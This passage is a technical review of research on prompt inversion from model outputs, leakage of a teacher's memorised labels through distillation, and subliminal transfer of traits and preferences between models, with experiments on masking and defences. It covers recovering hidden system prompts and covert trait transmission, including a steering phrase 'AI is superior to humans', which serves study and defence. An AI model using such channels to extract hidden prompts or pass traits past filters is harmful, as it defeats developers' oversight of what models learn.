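Part of this gain comes from the words of the answer. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts, and in one example the inverter could identify the word "afraid" in the prompt only after the model had written "fear". The first inverter to use text alone recovered no prompts exactly, but it had only one sampled output to work with. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes an inverter that reads several outputs from the same prompt. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, it recovered 21% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat and 41%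 of those to the base model, without any probabilities.

A better decoder can recover a prompt from a single response. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) had the target model generate a large amount of text, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result to predict the previous token instead of the next. After further training on 400 real prompts and responses, this inverse model recovered 64.8% of 100 test prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat. It recovered 17% on Llama-2 7B Chat, which tokenizes text differently from the inverse model.

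The decoder's training data matters just as much. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained the original probability inverter on 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets, instead of 2.33 million in all. It recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly, while the text inverter recovered 4%. Their method, which reuses the target model as part of the decoder, improved BLEU scores by an average of 4.77 points over earlier methods.

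System prompts have proved harder to recover than user prompts. Nazir and colleagues obtained BLEU scores of only 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts before further training. They think this is because developers train chat models not to reveal them.

### Facts the student never saw

Unlike an inverter, a student in distillation does not learn from examples that come with the right answer, but the random-label experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová showed that it can still pick up some of what the teacher memorised. In a version with 20 labels instead of three, students given soft labels for 60% of the points correctly labelled about 66% of the rest, compared with 6% for students given hard labels.

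The simplest case shows how this is possible. A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each of the d numbers in its input by a weight, adds up the results to get one logit, and chooses the class by the logit's sign. Suppose that d is 2 and the teacher has memorised three examples with the weights (3, −1):

| Input | Teacher's logit | Memorised label | Seen by the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
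| (1, 0) | 3 | + | Yes |
| (0, 1) | −1 | − | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 2 | + | No |

The student's two logits give two equations in two unknowns, the weights. Solving them gives weights of 3 and −1, so the student can calculate that the third logit is 2 and the third label is plus. The hard labels "plus" and "minus" would not determine the third label, because weights of (1, −3) fit them equally well but make it minus.

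For larger problems, let n be the number of examples the teacher memorises and ρ the share of them that the student sees. Two thresholds then decide whether the student can recover everything:

- **Memorisation by the teacher:** n/d ≤ 2. By a theorem of Thomas Cover, a linear classifier can fit random labels for up to about two examples per dimension when d is large.
- **Identification of the teacher:** n/d ≥ 1/ρ. The student has ρn equations for d unknown weights, so it needs ρn to be at least d.

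Both conditions can hold only if the student sees at least half the examples. Behrens and Zdeborová checked the thresholds with 1,600 dimensions and ρ = 0.8. The student passed 99% accuracy on the held-out fifth at n/d = 1.26, close to the predicted 1.25, and the teacher could memorise every label up to n/d = 1.96. At n/d = 1.26, the student used about 1,600 logits to work out some 400 labels it had never seen. With fewer examples, it made mistakes but did better than chance.

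More classes make the hidden information easier to recover, because each soft label supplies an equation for every class. In experiments with up to 50 classes, the number of examples a teacher could memorise grew roughly as dc/log c, where c is the number of classes, while the number the student needed to identify the teacher didn't grow with c. With more classes, a student can therefore recover everything the teacher memorised from a smaller fraction of the examples.

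Neural networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. Behrens and Zdeborová used teachers and students with 500 hidden ReLU units, 1,000 input dimensions and 100 classes. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 examples, the student's accuracy on unseen labels rose gradually with the share of examples used to train it. When the teacher had memorised 100,000, a student trained on a small share did worse and could not fit its training examples. Once the share was large enough, the student's accuracy on both seen and unseen labels jumped to 100%.

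The jump also appeared while a single student was training. Just before it, the student performed about as well on its training examples as a control student whose soft labels the researchers had shuffled among examples of the same class. They concluded that a student can either memorise the soft labels one by one, which reveals a little about the unseen examples, or find the teacher's own function, which reveals everything about them. Behrens and Zdeborová stress in their ICLR 2026 abstract that perfect recovery, in logistic regression and in these small networks, means matching the teacher on all possible inputs.

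### Temperature and the smallest entries

Temperature strongly affected how much information leaked to the students. At temperatures near zero, soft labels become hard labels and carry nothing about the teacher's other memories, while at extremely high temperatures they become uniform. Between these extremes, higher temperatures pushed the student towards copying the teacher's function and lower ones towards learning only the correct class.

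The difference appeared in small transformers trained on a task with real structure, adding two numbers modulo 113. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers on 30% of possible sums and stopped some early, after they had memorised those sums but before they had learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers did better on sums the teacher had memorised but the student had not seen than on sums new to both models. With enough soft labels, they got all the memorised sums right, but they did not learn the rule, even after training five times as long as the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference, and students with enough data learned to add.

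Temperature affects prompt inversion and student training differently because the inverter and the student use the probabilities in different ways. The inverter takes log probabilities as input and was trained on them at temperature 1, where it works best. A student learns through its loss, where a higher temperature gives more weight to differences among the wrong answers.

The smallest entries also mattered for students. In the ReLU experiments, Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest 1, 10 or 50 of the 100 probabilities in every soft label to zero. Zeroing even one entry greatly reduced accuracy where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher, and zeroing more reduced it further. They suggest that passing on only the top k values may prevent this kind of leak. However, some of the lost accuracy may come from misleading targets rather than missing information, because a zero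 trains the student to treat a class as impossible when the teacher did not.

They also tested where the student gets its information about a class. When they removed all examples of one class from the training data but left its probabilities in the other soft labels, the student still recognised most held-out examples of that class. Its accuracy on the class collapsed when they instead kept those examples and deleted the class from the soft labels of all examples of other classes.

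### From accuracy to bits

The experiment closest to a language model used GPT-2, with an added layer that chose among 1,000 classes. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random class. Students also started from the pre-trained GPT-2 and learned from the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences predicted the classes of the rest with 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 0.1%. No GPT-2 student classified every unseen sequence correctly, even when Behrens and Zdeborová varied the settings.

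Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into bits. If Y is a label with M equally likely values and S is the trained student, which gets it wrong with probability e, then

I(Y;S) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the information needed to name the label, and the other two are the most uncertainty that can remain at that error rate. For the student that saw 80% of the sequences, M is 1,000 and e is 0.348:

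I(Y;S) ≥ 9.97 − 0.93 − 3.47 = 5.57 bits

The labels are independent of one another, so we can add up the bounds. The 1,200 held-out labels give about 6,700 bits. All of this must have come through the 4,800 soft labels, since the student had no other source of information about random labels it never saw. That is 1.4 bits per soft label. The same calculation for all three students gives these lower bounds:

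| Soft labels used | Labels held out | Accuracy | Bits per held-out label | Total bits | Bits per soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 21.3% | 1.4 | 6,600 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 52.4% | 4.2 | 12,700 | 4.2 |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | 65.2% | 5.6 | 6,700 | 1.4 |

The most accurate student has the lowest figure per soft label, mainly because it had so few labels left to predict. Even with perfect accuracy, its figure would have been only 2.5 bits. The result is similar for the ReLU network that recovered everything. Its student was trained on 65,000 soft labels and correctly predicted the other 35,000 at 6.6 bits each, or about 3.6 bits per soft label.

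These bounds show that ordinary training, with no agreed code, can extract several bits of unrelated memorized information per soft label on average. They don't give the maximum, because Fano's inequality uses only the student's top answer and ignores what a student has learned when it ranks the right class second. The averages also don't mean that each soft label contains a separate few bits. In the logistic example, the third label can be determined only from both logits together. At 16 bits per number, a soft label over 1,000 classes could hold up to 16,000 bits, so the measured amounts are well under a thousandth of the capacity.

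The conditions also favoured the leak, because the teacher had just learned a few thousand random facts, and the student had the same architecture and starting point and trained on the same soft labels 200 times at a high temperature. Distillation on natural text passes on less of what a teacher has memorised. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* finds that, across three families of language models, distilled students memorised less than half as much training data as models trained with standard fine-tuning. Examples that are easy for any model to memorise made up about 95% of what the students retained.

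In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination*, Luo et al. (2026) studied a practical case in which the teacher has seen a benchmark's test questions and the student has not. On most real classification benchmarks, distillation largely removed the unfair advantage. More of it reached the student when they made the test data less similar to the training data, perhaps because the student's own examples then taught it less about the test questions, so what the teacher had memorized helped more.

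## Why does matching unrelated outputs pass on a trait?

The students in the random-label experiments learned unseen labels from soft labels for the same task. A trait can also pass through outputs unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reproduced this effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and they proved a theorem that explains part of it.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues used a classifier with 13 logits, ten for the digits and three auxiliary logits with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify MNIST digits with a loss that used only the ten class logits. The student started from the same initial random weights as the teacher and trained only on images of random noise, learning to reproduce the teacher's three auxiliary logits for each image. They then tested the student on real digits using its class logits, which the student's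 training loss had not used. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting accuracy as over 50%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The auxiliary logits can carry information about digits because the network computes them from the same hidden layers as the class logits. Training on digits changes those layers, so the teacher's auxiliary logits change too, even though the loss doesn't include them.

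*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with two hidden layers of 256 units. The students averaged 55.3%, but single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The loss compared the softmax of the three auxiliary logits. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change their softmax, so each noise image gave the student only two independent numbers to learn from.

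Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran several controls on a network with one hidden layer:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher, all layers trained | 75.2% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, only the auxiliary output weights trained | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
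| No distillation | 8.4% |

The student's hidden layer therefore has to change, and in this set-up the student must also start from the same weights as the teacher. Changing only the biases, the constants added at each unit, is not enough, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that students trained with only that change stayed near 10%.

### The single-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student that shares the teacher's starting weights. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move towards the teacher's or, at worst, sideways.

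Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, give a short derivation for a squared-error loss. Let t be the teacher's displacement, meaning its final weights minus the shared starting weights. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each matched output changes per unit change in each weight. If the displacement is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J t. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by

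s ≈ η JᵀJ t

To see whether s points towards the teacher, take its inner product with t:

t · s ≈ η (J t) · (J t) = η ‖J t‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the angle between the two displacements is at most 90 degrees. A symmetric matrix that never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees, such as JᵀJ, is called positive semidefinite. An average of such matrices over many inputs is also positive semidefinite. For a loss on probabilities, the matrix becomes JᵀHJ, where H is also positive semidefinite, so the angle is still at most 90 degrees.

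For example, a network might have two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit with value w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The class logit equals this value, and the auxiliary logit is half of it. Suppose training on the real task changes the teacher's weights (w₁, w₂) by (0.3, 0.1).

On the noise image (1, −1), the teacher's auxiliary logit is now 0.1 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 1, the student's update is (0.05, −0.05). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the update's inner product with the teacher's displacement, (0.3, 0.1), is still positive, at 0.01. On the noise image (1, 1), the gap is 0.2 and the update is (0.1, 0.1). The two updates sum to (0.15, 0.05), half of the teacher's displacement. The student's class logit depends on the same two weights, so it changes in the same direction as the teacher's, although the student was not trained to match it. A noise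 image of (1, −3) would have produced no update, because the teacher's auxiliary logit for it did not change.

Moving the student's weights towards the teacher's can pass on the trait because it can lower the student's loss on the teacher's task. If the teacher took a single small gradient step on that loss, its weight change t points in the direction of steepest descent, so a student update with a positive inner product with t must also lower the student's loss. A real teacher takes many steps along a curved path, so moving towards its final weights usually lowers the student's loss but is not guaranteed to.

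The theorem covers only the student's first step, and only when both models start from the same weights. It also gives the sign of the student's movement but not its size, so it is compatible with a student that learns almost nothing.

### From one step to many

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary logits with the gradient for classifying digits. The student followed only the first. The two gradients had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. The network had about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The alignment was therefore very weak but usually positive, so it could add up over the roughly 300 steps of training.

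The researchers then removed this alignment by subtracting the part of the student's gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the alignment was positive. Accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, about chance, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. The procedure left steps with negative alignment unchanged, so it pushed slightly against learning digits, and the student's loss on digits rose. The fall to chance may therefore overstate how much of the transfer depends on alignment, but it would be hard to explain if alignment played no part. As a defence, the method works only for someone who already knows the trait and can compute its gradient.

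Liminal training, which Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed in 2025, does not require that knowledge. It penalizes the student for departing from the outputs of the untrained starting model, then gradually removes the penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that it suppressed transfer in small language models. Kitkana and Arora kept the penalty at full strength for the first of five passes through the data and let it fade to zero over the rest. The penalty weakened the alignment early on and slowed the student's progress on digits, but progress sped up again as the penalty faded. Final accuracy was 49.0%, not far below the 55.3% of ordinary students.

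To explain why such a weak alignment persists, Li and colleagues split the student's change on a given digit image into a useful part, which is positive semidefinite like the one in the theorem, and two disturbances. One arises because the Jacobian changes as the weights move, and the other comes from everything the teacher learned from other images. Either can outweigh the useful part on a single step. Li and colleagues argue that the disturbances average out over many steps while the useful part accumulates. The measured alignment fits this account, but the averaging is an assumption about training and does not follow from the algebra.

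### What sets the amount

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, looked for a quantity that would predict how much a student learns. The best candidate was the cosine between the student's first update, d, and the teacher's displacement:

coverage = d · t / (‖d‖ ‖t‖)

Anyone with the starting weights, the trained teacher and the noise images can compute coverage before the student trains. Madl measured it under 54 conditions that varied the brightness, frequency content and statistical distribution of the noise, then trained students under each. The rank correlation between coverage and the students' accuracy on digits was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

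Other plausible predictors of accuracy failed. The size of the first gradient had a rank correlation of −0.36 with accuracy, because very bright or dark noise produced large gradients but little transfer. The improvement in the student's fit to the auxiliary logits had a correlation of −0.13. So a student can imitate the teacher's outputs closely without acquiring the trait, if the changes that improve its imitation point in other directions.

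Madl also used coverage to predict accuracy in advance. For high-pass noise, which contains only fine detail, the predicted accuracy was 81.5%, and students trained on it reached 82.5%. This noise had seemed unlikely to teach a student about smooth digits, but it probably worked because recognising digits depends on edges and strokes. In another test, Madl blended two kinds of noise to raise coverage from 0.012 to 0.042 while keeping the overall strength of the noise constant, and accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. A coverage of 0.042 is still a small cosine, so most of the student's first update is unrelated to the teacher's displacement.

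The student copies the particular teacher it was trained on, including its mistakes. When Madl trained a teacher on digits with systematically swapped labels, the student gave the swapped answers more often than chance.

The cosine was less informative outside this setting. In a small transformer, the rank correlation fell to 0.45. In pretrained language models, preferences for single words also reached students with different starting weights, so a measure based on shared starting weights cannot explain that transfer.

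The numbers of outputs and examples also matter. Brockers and colleagues varied both, using a network with a final hidden layer of 256 units. With one auxiliary logit and very many noise images, students reached 83% accuracy, which then declined as more images were added. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding auxiliary logits raised accuracy to at most about 29%. Each auxiliary logit gives the student one weighted sum of the teacher's hidden values, and each image gives those sums at one more point, so neither fully replaces the other. Transfer was weaker on harder tasks. As the teacher had to distinguish more classes of handwritten characters, up to 47, the students' accuracy fell faster than the teacher's.

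Li and colleagues found a similar limit in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained students to match only some of the 3,584 entries in the hidden state of a teacher that preferred cats. Students that matched one randomly chosen entry named cats as their favourite animal about 6% of the time, against a baseline of about 3%. The rate was 50% to 63% with two to five entries and about 88% with 500, close to the teacher's 90%. A simple preference apparently changes so much of the hidden state that a few entries are enough to reveal it.

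### Information that the student cannot use

A teacher's learning rate also affects how much it passes on. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), Chauhan and Shah trained teachers at different rates, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. At a rate of 0.0003, the teacher classified 94.3% of digits correctly and its student 54.3%. At 0.01, the teacher scored 94.8% but its student only 10.4%. The teacher trained at the higher rate had moved much further from the shared starting weights, and the approximation behind the theorem no longer held. Teachers trained at very low rates also passed on less, because they had learned less. Zhang and Chen found the same rise and fall in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

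Chauhan and Shah tested whether the distant teacher's auxiliary logits had stopped carrying information about digits by estimating the mutual information between the digit in a test image and the teacher's three auxiliary logits for that image. The estimate was 1.84 bits for the teacher whose student did well and 1.79 bits for the one whose student learned nothing. The maximum for ten equally likely digits is 3.32 bits.

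Combining several teachers gave a similar result. The student matched the averaged auxiliary logits of one teacher that shared its starting weights and up to four that did not. Its accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five, although the mutual information between the averaged logits and the digit was still about 1.84 bits with five teachers. Averaging also shrinks the differences between outputs, but correcting for this lowered accuracy further, to about 14%. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the student can use the information only when its internal representation aligns with the teacher's, and that signals from teachers with unrelated representations cancel out.

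The estimates describe what the auxiliary logits reveal about a digit when the network's input is an image of one. The student learned only from the teacher's responses to noise, which might reveal less about how the teacher classifies digits. The successful and unsuccessful students therefore may not have received equal amounts of usable information, but the experiments do show that a teacher's auxiliary logits can depend strongly on the digit without passing on the ability to recognise it.

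### Output heads or hidden layers?

The theorem assumes that the student and teacher start with the same weights. Brockers and colleagues tested which weights need to match by replacing one part of each student with new random weights before training. They call the output weights for the class logits the class head and those for the auxiliary logits the auxiliary head.

Replacing both hidden layers reduced transfer, but it recovered once the student matched enough auxiliary logits. Replacing the auxiliary head reduced transfer severely, and replacing the class head left the student at chance, however many auxiliary logits it matched. Students that shared both heads with the teacher learned to classify digits even with one more or one fewer hidden layer, and so did a convolutional network, a different design for images, that shared both heads. Brockers and colleagues conclude that transfer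 depends on compatible heads, not shared hidden layers.

Matching the auxiliary logits can pass on the trait because they are fixed weighted sums of the teacher's hidden values. If the hidden layer has 256 units, 256 independent sums determine its values completely, and fewer sums determine them partly. A student with the same auxiliary head can learn to produce similar hidden values on noise. If it then does the same on real digits, the shared class head will turn those values into the right answers. The student's hidden layers don't have to start out similar to the teacher's, but the student needs enough outputs to match and a suitable width. Students that were too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's values, and students that were too wide fitted the noise images without generalising.

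Transfer can also fail when teacher and student share all their starting weights. It collapsed when Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide. Random variation in the gradients had turned the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's. Keeping that head fixed during training made the decline much slower.

Li and colleagues instead attribute transfer to the shared hidden layers, and their controls show that learning takes place there. Whether those layers need the same starting weights is a separate question, and comparing identical and different starts for the whole network can't answer it. The layer experiments by Chauhan and Shah support both findings. Freezing the student's first layer cut accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing its output weights left it at 38.2%. In a separate set of runs, replacing all the output weights before training cut accuracy from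 64.3% to 9.3%.

The remaining disagreement comes mostly from differences in how many outputs the student matches. When the student matches only a few auxiliary logits, as in the original experiment, starting with the same hidden-layer weights as the teacher makes a large difference. Brockers and colleagues show that matching more outputs can make up for different starting weights.

In language models too, transfer is usually much stronger between copies of one model, even when students learn from sampled text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every control student, and their median gain in the probability of naming it was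 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and their pre-training data came in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Even 19% is far more than chance would produce, so a shared start is not necessary for transfer. In OLMo, another family of models, sharing the pre-training data helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights.

### Gradient descent as a decoder

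In most of these experiments, the auxiliary logits had no other purpose, and the student could match them on unlimited noise. Zhang and Chen tested a more ordinary output, the logits for classifying digits. They trained a network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and matched only the teacher's digit logits, on digit images. With two convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. With a simple network of four hidden units, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as the teacher, and wider networks passed on less.

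Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's change is visible in the outputs the student matches. They calculated, to a first approximation, the weight changes that could be inferred from the digit logits, and measured what share of the push towards confusing trousers and sandals these contained. The share was close to zero for the convolutional networks, 0.11 for the small simple network, and 0.73 for a quantum neural network (a quantum circuit with adjustable settings), whose student was almost as confused as its teacher. The measure correctly ranked the networks by how much transferred, but it did not directly give the size of the transfer.

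Gradient descent may fail to recover a change even when the outputs fully reveal it. In the earlier network with two weights, the teacher moved by (0.3, 0.1). If the noise images are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the teacher's auxiliary logits are 0.15 and 0.005 higher than the student's. Someone who knows how the network works can divide these differences by 0.5 and 0.05 to recover both displacements exactly. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent covers 94% of the distance for the first weight in ten steps, but only 2.5% for the second. The second weight would need about 1,150 steps to reach 94%, because the second image is dim and the speed of learning depends on the square of its brightness.

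Channel capacity is defined for the best possible decoder, but gradient descent is a fixed one. At each step, it multiplies the differences between the student's and teacher's outputs by Jᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the student's outputs with respect to its weights and changes slowly during training. If a sender adds numbers to the logits that no small change in the student's weights could even partly reproduce, multiplying them by Jᵀ gives zero, so they add nothing to the update, even though someone who knew the code could still read them.

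The limit applies to both deliberate and accidental signals. In Kitkana and Arora's runs, 60,000 noise images with two usable numbers each gave the student 120,000 numbers about a teacher with about 270,000 weights. At 32 bits per number, these could hold about 3.8 million bits. The student needed only the part that moved its hidden layers towards recognising digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part, the student's fit to the other numbers hardly changed.

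## Can a preference pass when its own words are removed from the targets?

A student can learn a teacher's preference for owls, for example, even if engineers remove "owl" from the soft labels before training. Madl tested this safeguard and found that the preference can still pass through the probabilities of related words. The safeguard is possible because every logit in a language model belongs to a word or part of a word, unlike the auxiliary logits in the digit experiments, which had no assigned meaning.

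### The masked-token experiment

Madl used two small pretrained language models, Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B. To make a teacher, Madl fine-tuned one of them to give a high probability to a single token, such as "seven" or "owl", stopping while the model could still write fluently. The student started as a copy of the original model and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on sequences of random tokens. The loss excluded the favoured token from both models' distributions, so the student was never directly trained to produce it.

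On neutral prompts, the student's probability for the token still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. Across teachers, the final probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.57 in Pythia and from 0.56 to 0.74 in Qwen. The effect was weaker on ordinary text from which Madl had deleted the token. There, the probability rose by 0.15 more than in a control.

Brand names passed in the same way. Across ten brands, the masked name reached an average probability of 0.40, and the students named the brand every time in free-form responses to 28 neutral prompts. For names made of several tokens, only the first token became more likely, and the students got no better at completing the name.

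Madl also masked all 55 single-token words on a public blocklist of offensive words. Five of these words still became a thousand to a hundred thousand times more likely in students whose teachers favoured them. The list covered at most five of the 40 tokens most closely related to each word.

### How related words give the preference away

Each logit is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, wᵢ, times the last hidden state, so if training shifts that state by Δh, the logit changes by

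Δzᵢ = wᵢ · Δh

Tokens whose rows point in similar directions therefore rise and fall together. Madl calls such tokens neighbours and measures their closeness by the cosine between their rows. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so many rows must share directions, and words with similar uses tend to be close together. The neighbours of "seven" include "six", "eight" and "nine", and those of "owl" include "eagle".

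For example, a model might have four tokens and a hidden state with two entries. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the teacher's hidden state by (1, 0):

| Token | Row | Change in the teacher's logit |
|---|---|---|
| seven | (2, 1) | +2 |
| eight | (2, 0) | +2 |
| carrot | (0, 2) | 0 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 |

The student trains on the soft labels without "seven". To match them, it must raise "eight" by 2 relative to "the" and leave "carrot" unchanged. The only shift that does both is (1, 0), which also raises "seven" by 2.

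One way to break this link is to exclude "eight" from the loss as well. Then nothing in the remaining targets pushes the student to change the first entry of its hidden state, and "seven" does not change. Another way is to subtract from the row for "seven" the part that points along the row for "eight". This leaves (0, 1), which is orthogonal to (2, 0), so a shift of (1, 0) no longer affects "seven".

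Madl tried both on Pythia-410M. The starting figure varied slightly from run to run but was always close to 0.5.

| Change to the experiment | Student's probability for the masked token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Mask the 5 nearest neighbours too | 0.33 |
| Mask the 20 nearest neighbours too | 0.21 |
| Mask the 100 nearest neighbours too | 0.03 |
| Mask equally many random tokens of similar frequency | 0.49 |
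| Make the token's row orthogonal to its neighbours | below 0.001 |
| Make the row orthogonal to random directions | about 0.5 |
| Keep the output layer fixed during training | 0.54 |

The edit to the row did little other damage. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before, and a student trained with the favoured token left in the loss still gave it a probability of 0.93. But subtracting part of a row also shortens it, which could have made the token less likely for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Madl therefore ran a test that left the row alone and used no fine-tuned teacher. The student's targets were the original model's probabilities with some extra probability on the neighbours of a masked token. When the neighbours received an extra 0.2, the masked token's probability rose to 0.07, and with 0.4 it rose to 0.13. Giving the same extra probability to random tokens had almost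 no effect. So raising the neighbours' probabilities is enough to install a preference, though a weaker one than a fine-tuned teacher passes on.

Masking 100 neighbours hardly reduces the information in the soft labels, because anyone who knows the teacher's unembedding matrix can calculate the missing logits from the roughly 50,000 that remain. The student still fails to learn the preference, probably because the remaining evidence about the shift is spread over unlikely tokens that hardly affect the training gradient.

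In the Pythia family, the effect grew with model size. Larger models might have been expected to show a smaller effect, because their wider hidden states leave more room for rows to point in different directions. After subtracting the rise in unrelated control tokens, Madl measured an effect of 0.02 with 70 million parameters, 0.51 with 410 million and 0.57 with 6.9 billion. Editing the row still reduced the effect in the largest model to nearly zero.

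The preference is unusually easy to pass on in these experiments because the teacher has a very strong preference for one token, and the likely tokens left in the targets are often related to it in meaning. A person who saw "six", "eight" and "nine" all become more likely could guess the missing word. Tang and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to prefer bears from synthetic documents. A student matched the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, first with the standard loss and then with 43 spellings of ten animal names removed from the loss. Removing the names sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it. The list covered ten animals, so it removed many related words along with "bear", but other words associated with bears may have remained.

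### Token entanglement

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that shared directions in the unembedding matrix explain subliminal learning from number sequences. In their account, called token entanglement, a model that favours "owl" also slightly favours certain unrelated tokens, such as "087". A student that learns to write "087" more often then becomes more likely to say "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later showed that transfer doesn't need entangled tokens, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts. They traced most of the signal to a few "divergence tokens", which appear where teachers with different preferences would continue differently.

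Later measurements also suggest that entanglement between animals and numbers is weak. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told Llama models that they loved a particular number and recorded how likely they were to name each of 18 animals as their favourite. The similarity between an animal's row and a number's row had an average correlation with this probability of 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

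Madl's result is compatible with these findings because the neighbours in the masked experiments are much closer than "owl" and "087" are. Madl trained students on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite digit and left that digit out of the loss. The digit's probability rose only from 0.00015 to 0.017, and making its row orthogonal to its neighbours removed this rise. Madl concludes that neighbours contribute to transfer through number sequences but may not be the main route.

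### The steering-vector account

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states to shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that a teacher with the system prompt "You love cats" behaves much like a model with such a vector added, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's number sequences.

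To find the teacher's vector, the researchers averaged the difference between its hidden states with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. They found the student's vector by comparing its hidden states before and after training. The two vectors became increasingly aligned as training went on, and further tests indicated that they mattered:

- **In the teacher:** Removing the vector while the teacher generated its numbers eliminated nearly all of the student's new preference. Adding the vector to a model without the cat prompt produced numbers that did pass on the preference.
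- **In the student:** Resetting the hidden states along the learned vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference. Adding the vector to the original model reproduced part of it.

The account also predicts which preferences will pass. The researchers built vectors for 16 animals and measured how well each one steered the original model. Steering strength had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the students' final preferences. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model, and students did not acquire preferences for those animals.

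In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's system prompt with a vector. They then recovered a close match to that vector from the number sequences alone, by training a single vector inside an otherwise frozen model. Their method also passed on whole phrases, such as "AI is superior to humans", which the students became more likely to produce, though the probability stayed low.

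Hadley and Gultepe found that in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers developed a matching vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when their new preference was just as strong. Part of the mismatch may arise because the reference vector was built from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the shift that a system prompt causes. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a working vector on the prompted teachers' data, which is harder to explain if a single vector accounts for most of the effect.

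### One direction, but how many traits?

Madl regards the neighbour and steering-vector accounts as two descriptions of one process, in which the student's hidden state shifts and the unembedding matrix turns that shift into higher logits for a group of related tokens. To test this, Madl took the student's average hidden-state shift, Δh, and used wᵢ · Δh, with a single scaling factor, to predict the change in each token's logit. These predictions explained 99.5% of the variance across six favoured tokens.

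This close fit mostly follows from the arithmetic. If the unembedding matrix W stays the same, the average logit change must equal W Δh exactly, where Δh is the average change in the hidden state. The student's unembedding matrix could change during training, and the fit shows that it hardly did. The fit does not show that the hidden state moved in the same way at every position, because the equation holds for the average even when the individual movements differ.

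The fit doesn't limit this route to one trait, since each favoured token had its own hidden-state shift, Δh. Pythia-410M's hidden state has 1,024 entries, so in principle a teacher could shift it along many independent directions at once. The practical limit is lower because related traits share directions, so a student that learns one partly learns the others.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this overlap. They trained one student for each of 30 teachers, every teacher with a different favourite colour, and recorded how each student's preference changed for all 30 colours. For teacher trait z and answer z′, the entry in their table is

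SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

where p_before and p_after are the student's probabilities for the answer before and after training. They built similar tables for animals and cities, with several models and kinds of training data. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. One teacher preferred vermilion, and its student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.9 nats compared with a control student, while "vermilion" gained only 0.16.

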